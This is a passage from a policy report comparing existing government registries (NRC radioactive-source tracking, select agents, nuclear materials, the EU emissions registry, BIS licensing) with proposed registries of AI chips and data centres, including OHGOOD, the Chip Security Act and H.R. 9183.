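Getting the states to join was harder. By June 2025, nearly 13 years after the licence database opened, 13 of the 39 Agreement States were using it and six more were moving to it. The other 20 kept their own databases. In slides published by the Organization of Agreement States (2021), the NRC told states that joining could take less than a year, depending on the availability of their own staff. It also addressed concerns about billing, since a state's billing office can't connect to the database directly and has to work from exported data. Adoption therefore seems to have depended less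 on the technology than on whether each state thought the change was worth the effort.

Low participation makes it hard to know what the database covers. The inspector general's 2025 audit described the database as a repository of all materials licences nationwide, but the NRC's *Web-Based Licensing (WBL) System*, as updated in April 2026, claims an up-to-date record only of the NRC's own licences. An official who found no entry for a company in a compute index would need to know which agencies contributed before concluding anything from its absence.

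The NRC requested $8.856 million to maintain and improve the licence database in the 2025 financial year. The auditors found that the database worked as designed, met its security requirements and generally satisfied users, but that its licensing and inspection sections lacked good-quality data and other NRC software couldn't readily use the data. Ten years earlier, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Web-Based Licensing System (WBL)* had recommended that staff work directly in the database and that the agency check changes to the data.

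In 2025, the system also logged out inactive users after about 20 minutes and made them close every browser tab before they could return. The agency had approved a 30-minute limit in 2016, but lost the exemption when it moved the system to a new security plan. Licensing staff who have to read long documents in other windows would plausibly use such a system as little as they could.

An index probably fits the American bodies that deal with compute better than any other design. These bodies could keep their own units and secrecy rules and would have to agree only on an identifier and a few fields. With an index, BIS could see that two sellers had applications pending for the same buyer, but an official would still have to notice them and add them up.

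### One database shared by several regulators

Two American regulators share responsibility for the same laboratories under the rules for dangerous pathogens. Select agents are germs and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and ricin, that American law treats as severe threats to health or agriculture. Before 2002 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) registered laboratories that sent or received them. Laboratories that only stored them didn't have to register, so the government had no national list of who held what. BIS's licence files likewise don't cover chips that never leave the country.

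Congress passed a law in June 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous autumn. By February 2003 the CDC and the Department of Agriculture had rules in force covering possession of dangerous biological agents. The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals or plants. A laboratory working with an agent that threatens both people and livestock, such as anthrax, registers with one of the two agencies, which coordinates with the other. Laboratories now deal with both agencies through one electronic system.

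A laboratory must get approval for each transfer of a select agent to another laboratory. The approval normally lasts 30 days, and the recipient must report the arrival within two business days. A chip licence query would need a similar expiring hold, although the pathogen rules don't use theirs to enforce a national limit.

GAO reported in 2017 that the programme wasn't fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture have their own laboratories. Its records also couldn't cover material that a laboratory wrongly thought was harmless. An Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over about 12 years, believing it had killed the bacteria.

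The programme regulates only a few hundred laboratories, so officials can examine each transfer. BIS could do the same for orders of thousands of chips, but it couldn't approve every new cloud customer this way.

#### Nuclear material counted by two agencies

The Energy Department and the NRC have shared a database of nuclear material for decades. The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System records uranium, plutonium and other materials at sites that either agency oversees. When one site ships material to another, both report the transaction, so the database can show whether the quantities agree. The agencies pay for it jointly.

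Its weaknesses have appeared when material left the agencies' direct control. In 2009 the Energy Department's inspector general found that the department couldn't accurately account for material it had provided to 15 of the 40 domestic facilities reviewed. The records were worse for exports. In 1993 the NRC told Congress that it could verify the location of only 1,160 of the roughly 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported, or about 7 per cent. In 2011 GAO found that the agencies still had no complete, current inventory of American nuclear material overseas.

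Highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb, and the countries receiving it had signed agreements about its use. If the United States still lost track of most of it, BIS can't expect to know where exported chips are from shipment records alone. Reports from both the sender and the receiver would help, but the monthly reports that BIS introduced in November cover only the exporter's side.

#### Tracking 80,000 radioactive sources

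The most detailed audits are of the National Source Tracking System, the second of the two databases behind the NRC's query service. The NRC runs it for itself and the Agreement States. It tracks more than 80,000 high-risk radioactive sources held by about 1,300 licensees, according to the NRC's *Integrated Source Management Portfolio (ISMP)*.

Officials proposed a national tracking system in May 2003 because they feared terrorists might use radioactive material in a "dirty bomb". A 2005 law made the system compulsory and required a way to identify each source individually, such as a serial number. The NRC then signed a contract worth about $15 million, including $3.1 million to build the system. It opened in December 2008, 18 months late, and the delay cost about $2.8 million. The inspector general attributed the delay to unclear procedures for reviewing security documents and coordinating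 the offices involved. By March 2010 the NRC had committed about $20 million to the contract, including $9.2 million for development, roughly three times the original development budget.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) found that only 41 per cent of companies had anyone with an account, although the NRC had designed the system for companies to enter their own data online. Opening an account required a notarised identity declaration and a smart card, and nearly half of the licensees who answered a survey said it had taken two to six months. Most companies without an account faxed their reports, and an NRC contractor typed them in. In December 2009 the contractor handled about 70 per cent of all transactions. The ceiling on the NRC's help-desk and user-support costs rose 54 per cent in the first year.

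As a result, about 19 per cent of the transfers in one report from December 2009 had been overdue for at least six months, meaning that a sender had reported a shipment but nobody had recorded its arrival. Some shipments also appeared twice. If a hospital reported a source's arrival before the contractor had entered the supplier's report, the hospital had to create a placeholder for the shipment, and the supplier's report then created a second record. Two countries counting the same chips could easily create duplicates in the same way, since an exporter's monthly report to BIS may be due weeks after the importer has declared the shipment.

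NRC staff said no tracked sources were reported lost or missing during the audit, so the overdue shipments were mostly due to late paperwork and mistakes. BIS would have more reason to worry, because if 19 per cent of the 879,868 chips it approved for China lacked a record of arrival, about 167,000 would appear to be missing, and smugglers might have some of them.

A chip registry would also have more items to track. BIS's approvals for China alone cover about 11 times as many chips as the NRC has sources in its system. At eight chips to a server, that is about 110,000 servers. Shipping them over a year would add about 300 records a day, compared with roughly 200 daily transactions in the NRC's system in 2010. Tracking servers would be manageable, particularly if a few large manufacturers reported electronically.

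A chip registry modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) system for tracking radioactive sources would show which company owned a chip and which building it was in, but not who was using it. Inspectors who X-ray pipelines often carry these sources between sites, and the NRC lets them record the location as "temporary job site" without an address. The licensee usually stays the same, though, whereas the users of a rented chip can change every hour without the chip moving.

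### One central registry

The EU's emissions market shows what a central registry can do when all its members are bound by the same law. Power stations, factories and airlines must hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and can trade allowances with one another. When the market opened in 2005, each country ran its own registry of accounts. A central log at the European Commission checked transfers within and between countries and could reject any that broke the rules. The log was a strict kind of index, since no transfer could go through without it.

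The log couldn't protect companies from weak security in a national registry. In January 2011 the Commission froze transfers in every registry after criminals got into companies' accounts and stole allowances worth about €30 million. Countries had to show that their registries were secure enough before reopening them. A 2009 EU law had already provided for a single registry, and the Commission finished moving more than 30,000 accounts into it in June 2012.

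The Union Registry can set amounts aside because an allowance exists only as an entry in it. A company can't transfer more than its balance, and a transfer reduces one balance as it increases another. National administrators still open the accounts and check who is behind them, so part of the old problem remains. The European Court of Auditors found in 2015 that the Commission had greatly improved the system, but that it still had weaknesses in opening accounts and monitoring transactions.

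Unlike an allowance, a chip still works if no register lists it, so a central registry of chips could be internally consistent and still be wrong. A central registry of chip export permissions could work much more like the EU's allowance registry, because BIS creates the permissions itself.

For the buyer with a limit of 75,000 chips, BIS would open an account with that balance for the whole corporate group. When the first seller applied to sell the buyer 50,000, the registry would put those chips on hold, leaving 25,000. The second seller's application for 50,000 would fail at once, and that seller could apply for 25,000 or wait. If BIS refused the first application, or the licence expired unused, the chips would go back into the balance. The registry could also keep separate totals of chips on hold, licensed and shipped, so nobody would confuse approvals with deliveries.

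The cap on H200s for China would be harder to track, because it depends on American sales. BIS would need frequent sales figures from Nvidia, and the balance left under the cap would be wrong whenever those figures arrived late or Nvidia corrected them. BIS could avoid approving too many chips by using the most recent audited figure, though exporters might then have to wait.

The EU example doesn't support putting all the bodies that deal with compute into one registry. EU member states all count tonnes of carbon dioxide under one law, whereas ERCOT counts megawatts, the NSF grants computing time and BIS licenses chips. These amounts don't count against a shared limit, so a central registry would have no shared balance to protect. Each limit needs only one registry that can enforce it, and that registry may cover a single agency's files.

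### The single licensing system promised in 2010

BIS would probably run any American registry of chip licences, and it has already tried once to join a shared system. In 2010 three agencies licensed exports under separate policies, two departments kept competing lists of controlled goods, and officials couldn't look up one another's decisions. That April, as GAO summarised it, the Obama administration proposed one list of controlled goods, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. The administration did create an enforcement coordination centre, but the departments still have separate lists and licensing agencies.

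The computer system was the cheapest of the four. Under the plan, BIS would replace its own licence-processing software with USXPORTS, which the Defense Department already had. BIS agreed in October 2010 to pay the department's technology security agency about $1.3 million to adapt USXPORTS, and expected to switch in February 2012. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Full Transition to the Nation's Single Export Licensing System Is Uncertain* (2016) found that BIS had spent nearly $2.6 million and still hadn't switched.

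Some of the early delay was technical. BIS had stored 15 years of licence data inconsistently in an outdated database, and sorting it out took six months and $291,000. Any agency that wants to add old licences to a chip registry should expect similar work.

Most of the delay came from the relationship between the two agencies. They disagreed about the format for exchanging data, and Defense officials questioned whether BIS needed some of its fields, so BIS had to check the changes line by line. Different BIS staff asked for different changes at product reviews. BIS's full-time project manager left after nine months and was not replaced. When work stopped in December 2012, BIS had accepted only 23 per cent of the functions the Defense agency had built.

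The agencies tried again in 2014. BIS reported 121 problems after testing. The Defense agency agreed that about a fifth of them clearly needed correcting, and attributed many of the rest to new requirements or to testers who didn't know the system. The auditors later checked 12 of the 121 and found that 10 had been resolved. But the agencies had met only twice in the seven months after testing ended, and BIS had meanwhile moved its licensing to a system it had built as a backup.

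Neither agency could overrule the other. The auditors recommended that future projects have a joint team with shared responsibility, and thought that a leader with authority over final decisions might have prevented some of the delays. The NRC's tracking system and the EU's registry both had serious problems, but each was required by law and had one body responsible for delivering it. For the licensing system, BIS and the Defense agency had a written agreement that they amended six times.

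The sixth amendment, in May 2015, provided only for a link between the two systems. BIS would process applications in its own system and send them to USXPORTS for other departments to review. BIS estimated that developing the link and running it for five months would cost $1.27 million. In 2016 staff were still moving the files by hand three times a day, because the Defense Department hadn't approved an automatic connection between BIS's unclassified system and its own classified one.

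The two systems were still separate when GAO reviewed them in 2025. Defense officials had also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions agreed by an interagency committee. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, saying that the conditions repeated what exporters had already promised or didn't apply to the sale. The officials discovered the changes while searching old cases for precedents. They would have learned of them sooner from a shared record that notified every reviewer of a change.

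BIS's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin modernising its computer systems. BIS told GAO that reviewers would benefit if documents it uploaded to its own system passed into USXPORTS, and if all reviewers could use one portal for classified information. BIS could keep its own database under both changes. It also agreed with GAO's recommendation to give the other departments access to everything relevant to a licence.

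## Proposed registries of AI chips and data centres

In other fields, governments mostly joined existing records, but much of the basic record for AI chips doesn't exist. BIS has licence files for some exports and Nvidia has its own sales ledger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that millions of AI-relevant chips already existed and knew of no central effort to track them. Several proposals and two bills in Congress would create registries, some of chips and others of the data centres that house them.

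### Registering every chip

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, asked how rival governments such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Under the chip registry they proposed, owners or data centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where. Anyone who sold a chip would have to update the entry with the new owner and location, and inspectors would visit sites to check a random sample of chips.

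Scher and Thiergart rate the registry as highly feasible within a year, assuming that governments around the world are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call this assumption very optimistic.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's account. Inspectors would need to know who owns the chips to choose which to examine. The same year, in a paper on chip smuggling to China, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry to help enforce export controls. A 2024 report summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence proposed an international registry, along with reporting of the computation used in training.

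The plan for OHGOOD, an international non-profit body that would record who owns each AI chip, gives the fullest account of how a registry would run from day to day. If Nvidia made 1,000 H200s, it would immediately send their identifiers to OHGOOD. When a server maker bought them, both companies would confirm the transfer within about seven days. The buyer's confirmation matters more, because without it an owner could claim to have sold chips it still had. If the server maker then sold the chips to a data centre in Johor, both would confirm that sale in the same way. The data centre would also report when it rented the chips out and when any of them broke or disappeared. When opening an account, each company would prove its identity and name the people who really control it.

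Chips that go to a buyer too small to train a risky model, such as a video gamer, would leave the register. OHGOOD would keep only a pointer, such as the retailer's order number, in case the chip turned up later in a large cluster.

To encourage owners to keep their entries current, the plan suggests a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of a chip's price. The manufacturer would pay it, and the registered owner would get it back over five years. On a $30,000 chip that is $1,500, or $300 a year. A data centre with 1,000 such chips would collect $300,000 a year for accurate entries, and unclaimed deposits would show OHGOOD which chips to investigate. One advantage is that only a few manufacturers would have to cooperate at the start. The deposit wouldn't stop smuggling, though, because an owner who could sell a chip to a smuggler for 6 per cent more than it was worth would still profit after losing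 the whole deposit.

OHGOOD is weakest on rentals, because its rules would allow a rental to be recorded a week after it began, when the customer might already have finished. It would also record chips' owners first and leave their data centre locations for later.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Global Compute Supply Registry" as part of a plan to halt AI training above a set amount of computation. The registry would work alongside customer checks, the tracking of key materials and documents showing who had held each chip. The goal is to follow chips from the factory to the organisations that could gather enough of them to train the most advanced models. Regulators would audit the supply chain and could fine data centres or seize chips. Most of the paper's mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart, so the two papers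 aren't independent evidence that a registry would work.

### Checking that the chips are there

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 per cent. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95 per cent chance of being in place. The chance that 59 chosen chips are all in place is 0.95^59, or about 0.05, so checking 59 chips will find at least one missing about 95 times in 100.

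The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 5 per cent of the chips were missing from a data centre with 100,000, inspectors would also need to check 59, but the missing chips would number 5,000. To have the same chance of noticing that 750 were missing, enough to reach the threshold in BIS's November rule, they would have to check about 400.

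Inspections can verify a chip registry only if an operator can't replace missing chips before the inspectors arrive or copy a missing chip's identity onto another one. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. Scher and Thiergart add that ordinary serial numbers wouldn't stop a determined cheat, and prefer an identifier that the chip can prove cryptographically.

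Such a chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply 4 milliseconds after sending its message, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without extracting the key and putting it in a device in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protected their keys well enough against a government, and expected secure replacements to take at least two years.

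Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a more modest standard, that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find. International nuclear inspectors use the same standard, and it fits a registry well because officials can tell from a broken seal which entries to distrust.

### Registering data centres

Scher and Thiergart also describe a registry of buildings, with 1 megawatt as a possible minimum. They equate that to about 1,000 H100s, though at 1,400 watts per chip it is nearer 700. The BIS threshold of 750 H100s, or 12 million TPP, needs slightly more than a megawatt, so the registry would include a site that needed a BIS licence for its H100s. It would miss some sites with newer chips, because about 333 B200s reach the same TPP on roughly 0.65 megawatts. Officials would have to keep lowering the power threshold as chips improved.

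A registry of data centres would cover thousands to tens of thousands of sites, because it might have to include buildings without AI chips whose owners could install them later. According to the 2023 estimate that Scher and Thiergart use, a cut-off of 10 megawatts would have reduced the number to about 500 worldwide.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless recommend concentrating on chips rather than data centres, because chips come from fewer than 20 factories. A government could train a large model on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites. Each site would be easy to hide because it would draw only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Splitting the work might cost 30 per cent more, but they think a state would pay it. A register of data centres would also include many irrelevant buildings, since more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than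 AI. Some of those buildings would run classified government networks that no country wants inspected.

These arguments assume an opponent with a government's money and intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart accept that tracking data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company has to buy land, hire builders and ask a utility for power. Texas already knows about hundreds of planned sites but struggles to work out which ones are real.

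### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is closer to creating a chip record than any international body. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether the chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version of it to the House's 2027 defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

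Under Huizenga's text, mechanisms that aren't on the chip would also count, such as regular on-site audits and periodic statements by an American company that it still controls all the chips and can account for them.

Under a separate power in the same text, Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current end-user of each covered chip, and may require anyone who designs, manufactures, sells, guards or exports the chips to supply the information. Rehman found the same option in the version that the committee passed in March, and argues that Congress should make the record compulsory because it would help to enforce export controls now and to verify a treaty later. Rehman claims no legal expertise but is right that the record is optional, since Commerce could carry out every duty in Huizenga's text without compiling one.

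Unless the government collected the location data, it would stay with manufacturers and operators until a check failed. The versions differ on what companies would then have to report. The March text required Commerce to make companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, while under Huizenga's version the final rule "may include" this duty. Under the Senate bill as introduced, companies would have had to report when they learned from a credible source that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

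By 4 December the act seemed likely to become law as part of the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed the previous day, and that negotiators had made only minimal changes. But Congress still had to pass the bill, and negotiators hadn't published the text, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the record was still optional or had been removed. If the one-year deadline in the earlier versions survived and the president signed the bill in December, Commerce would have to require the mechanisms by December 2027. The original bill allowed 180 days.

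Lau and colleagues report that Commerce put Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, on the Entity List on 23 November, along with six other South-East Asian companies. The listing warns exporters and restricts future sales, but it doesn't show where the chips Megaspeed already bought have gone. A record of each chip's location and user could have given investigators a place to start, provided someone had kept it up to date.

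Nvidia is building part of this record itself. It said on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's requirement weakens that objection, although software that works with willing customers may still fail against smugglers. The software also wouldn't cover AMD's chips.

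### H.R. 9183 and data centres above 50 megawatts

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, on 8 June 2026 with Nanette Barragán of California. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill would require operators of AI facilities with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the full range of the facilities' environmental effects. The EPA would publish the reports, apart from confidential business information.

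Fifty megawatts would power about 36,000 H100s at 1,400 watts each, so the bill would cover far fewer sites than a 1-megawatt registry. The bill applies to single facilities and to any "connected group" of them. If a shared computer network is enough to connect facilities, the 20 sites of 5,000 chips would have to report, since together they draw well over 100 megawatts. If facilities must be on neighbouring land or share a power supply to count as connected, none of the 20 would have to report.

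The penalties are weak. The EPA would first ask a late operator to correct the failure, and could fine it only if the report was still missing six months after the due date. The bill doesn't set the size of the fine, and it authorises no extra money for the EPA to receive or check the reports. It is still much stricter than a 2024 Senate bill, which would have made reporting voluntary.

H.R. 9183 went to two House committees, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a mandatory Senate version, S. 4727, the next day. Both bills, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire in early January, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Anyone who reintroduces them might have to settle the threshold, because the Ratepayer Protection Act concerned data centres above 100 megawatts. The House passed that act 417–3 in September, but the Senate blocked it.

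#### Joining existing records or adding another

The table compares the two bills with the proposals. The row for the Chip Security Act uses Huizenga's text.

| Registry | What triggers an entry | Who reports | How officials would check it | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry (Scher and Thiergart) | Owning a chip, then each sale | Owners and data centre operators | Inspections of random samples | AI chips, probably a few million in 2024 |
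| Data-centre registry (Scher and Thiergart) | Power use above about 1 megawatt | Operators | Inspections, comparison with power use | Thousands to tens of thousands of sites |
| OHGOOD | Manufacture, sale, rental, loss | Manufacturers, sellers, buyers, cloud companies | Random samples, unclaimed deposits | Chip owners first, sites possibly later |
| Chip Security Act | Export, if Commerce chooses to keep a record | Anyone in the supply chain whom Commerce asks | Audits, company statements or location checks | Exported AI chips |
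| H.R. 9183 | Capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts | Operators | EPA follow-up | Large AI sites |

Each bill would add a separate record. Commerce's chip record would be the easier of the two to link to existing records, because BIS already holds export licences and the monthly reports for five countries, although those reports lack serial numbers. Huizenga's text doesn't require Commerce to link the files, but one department would hold them all. The text also applies the secrecy provision that covers licence applications, so utilities and state regulators would know no more than they do now.

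H.R. 9183 would send data about buildings to the EPA, which has no role in licensing chips. The EPA's Facility Registry Service gives each site a single number and links it to environmental records from federal programmes and many states. If the EPA used those numbers in its data centre reporting, an official could connect a data centre's annual report with its air permit. Connecting the report with a request for grid power would still depend on ERCOT or a utility asking for the same number. The bill would also have the EPA conduct a one-year study of AI's environmental effects with the Energy Department and the federal energy regulator, but the study would not create a shared file.

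The two records would barely overlap. Huizenga's text doesn't direct Commerce to cover chips inside the United States, and the EPA would have no reason to count them. Halden, the invented developer, had at least 39,000 chips that appeared in none of its four filings. If they were all in one American building, they would draw about 55 megawatts and the EPA would receive a report on the building. If they were split evenly between two unconnected sites, neither new record would include them.

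### China's computing platform

China is trying to connect its data centres for a different purpose, to sell computing power that would otherwise go unused. Local governments and companies built many data centres after 2022, when Beijing launched a programme to move computing work to the country's west, and a lot of them ran far below capacity. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to link public computing resources so that a customer in one province could find and rent machines in another. It called for common standards, rules and identifiers by 2026, and standardised connections across the country by 2028.

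A national catalogue, the China Computing Power Platform, was already running. Ten provincial-level regions, including Shanghai, Jiangsu and Xinjiang, had connected their own platforms to it by August 2025. It is unclear how many resources now carry one of the planned identifiers.

China's plan gives priority to a common identifier across offices, and American agencies have no equivalent. If city governments used it on their computing vouchers, Shenzhen and Shanghai could notice that they were both subsidising time on the same machines under the same contract. But the platform is closer to a marketplace than to a licence register. Operators have a commercial reason to list machines they want to rent out, but not those they use themselves or bought through smugglers. A full catalogue of public computing power could therefore omit the chips of most interest to BIS.

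### Objections and replies

A central registry would attract thieves and spies. A list of addresses would show where to find chips worth $30,000 each, and anyone who combined recent transfer records with ship or flight tracking might locate chips in transit. The OHGOOD plan is exposed to this risk because it would make ownership public by default, so that researchers could spot errors and companies would find it harder to hide chips. Security and public scrutiny are compatible up to a point, since a registry could publish totals by country a few months late and show addresses only to inspectors. Hackers could steal the allowances themselves from the EU's emissions registry but would get only information from a chip registry, though a foreign army might value that information more.

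Companies also object that the entries would expose trade secrets, since competitors could infer a lot about the model a developer will release next year from the number of chips it buys this spring. The Chip Security Act addresses this with confidentiality, which protects companies but keeps other agencies and the public uninformed. Asking for consent is unlikely to produce a public list either, judging by how few Texas developers let ERCOT publish their energy and water use. The Leverhulme Centre's summary of the 2024 report recommends leaving out small-scale computing and using techniques that reveal as little as possible, which would at least protect universities and small firms.

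The cost of the database looks minor. The NRC's 2025 request for its licence database was just under $9 million, and a chip registry that cost the same and covered a million chips would add about $9 to the price of each. Inspections would cost much more, because people have to travel to sites around the world. Like the security that Texas asks for, a chip deposit would be hardest on small companies, since a start-up buying 10,000 chips would in effect lock up $15 million. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings without changing who owns them, which would save inspectors time, and offering small owners tax breaks to take part.

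Registry entries go out of date as chips fail, move and change owners. Random checks would measure a registry's error rate, so officials would know roughly how far to trust it. Comparing a site's electricity use with its declared chips is cheaper and can run all year, but Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power data wrongly suggests AI training. Scher and Thiergart note that the comparison is difficult where old and new chips, or AI and non-AI machines, share a building.

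The hardest objection to a chip registry concerns chips sold before it opens. If the world's computing power doubled every year, these would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three, so the registry could still follow the most powerful developers, who will need the newest hardware. The old chips would remain a problem if the aim is to stop anybody from training a model above a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Registering old chips means relying on owners to declare them and on informants to report those who don't, which is slow work and a reason to begin early.

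A single office with this list would have great power over companies that can't operate without chips. The 2024 report's safeguards include periodically reviewing which technologies need controls and giving companies procedural protections. The Chip Security Act offers little procedural protection, since Huizenga's text extends to it the 2018 law's exemption from ordinary judicial review. Under the Act, nothing in the section may be read to "direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch for remote shutdown, but that wording doesn't forbid one. OHGOOD would be a non-profit without licensing powers, which separates keeping the list from deciding who gets chips. Yet the same plan suggests using the list to cut off organisations that repeatedly break the rules from advanced chips worldwide, and an organisation cut off by mistake would need somewhere to appeal.
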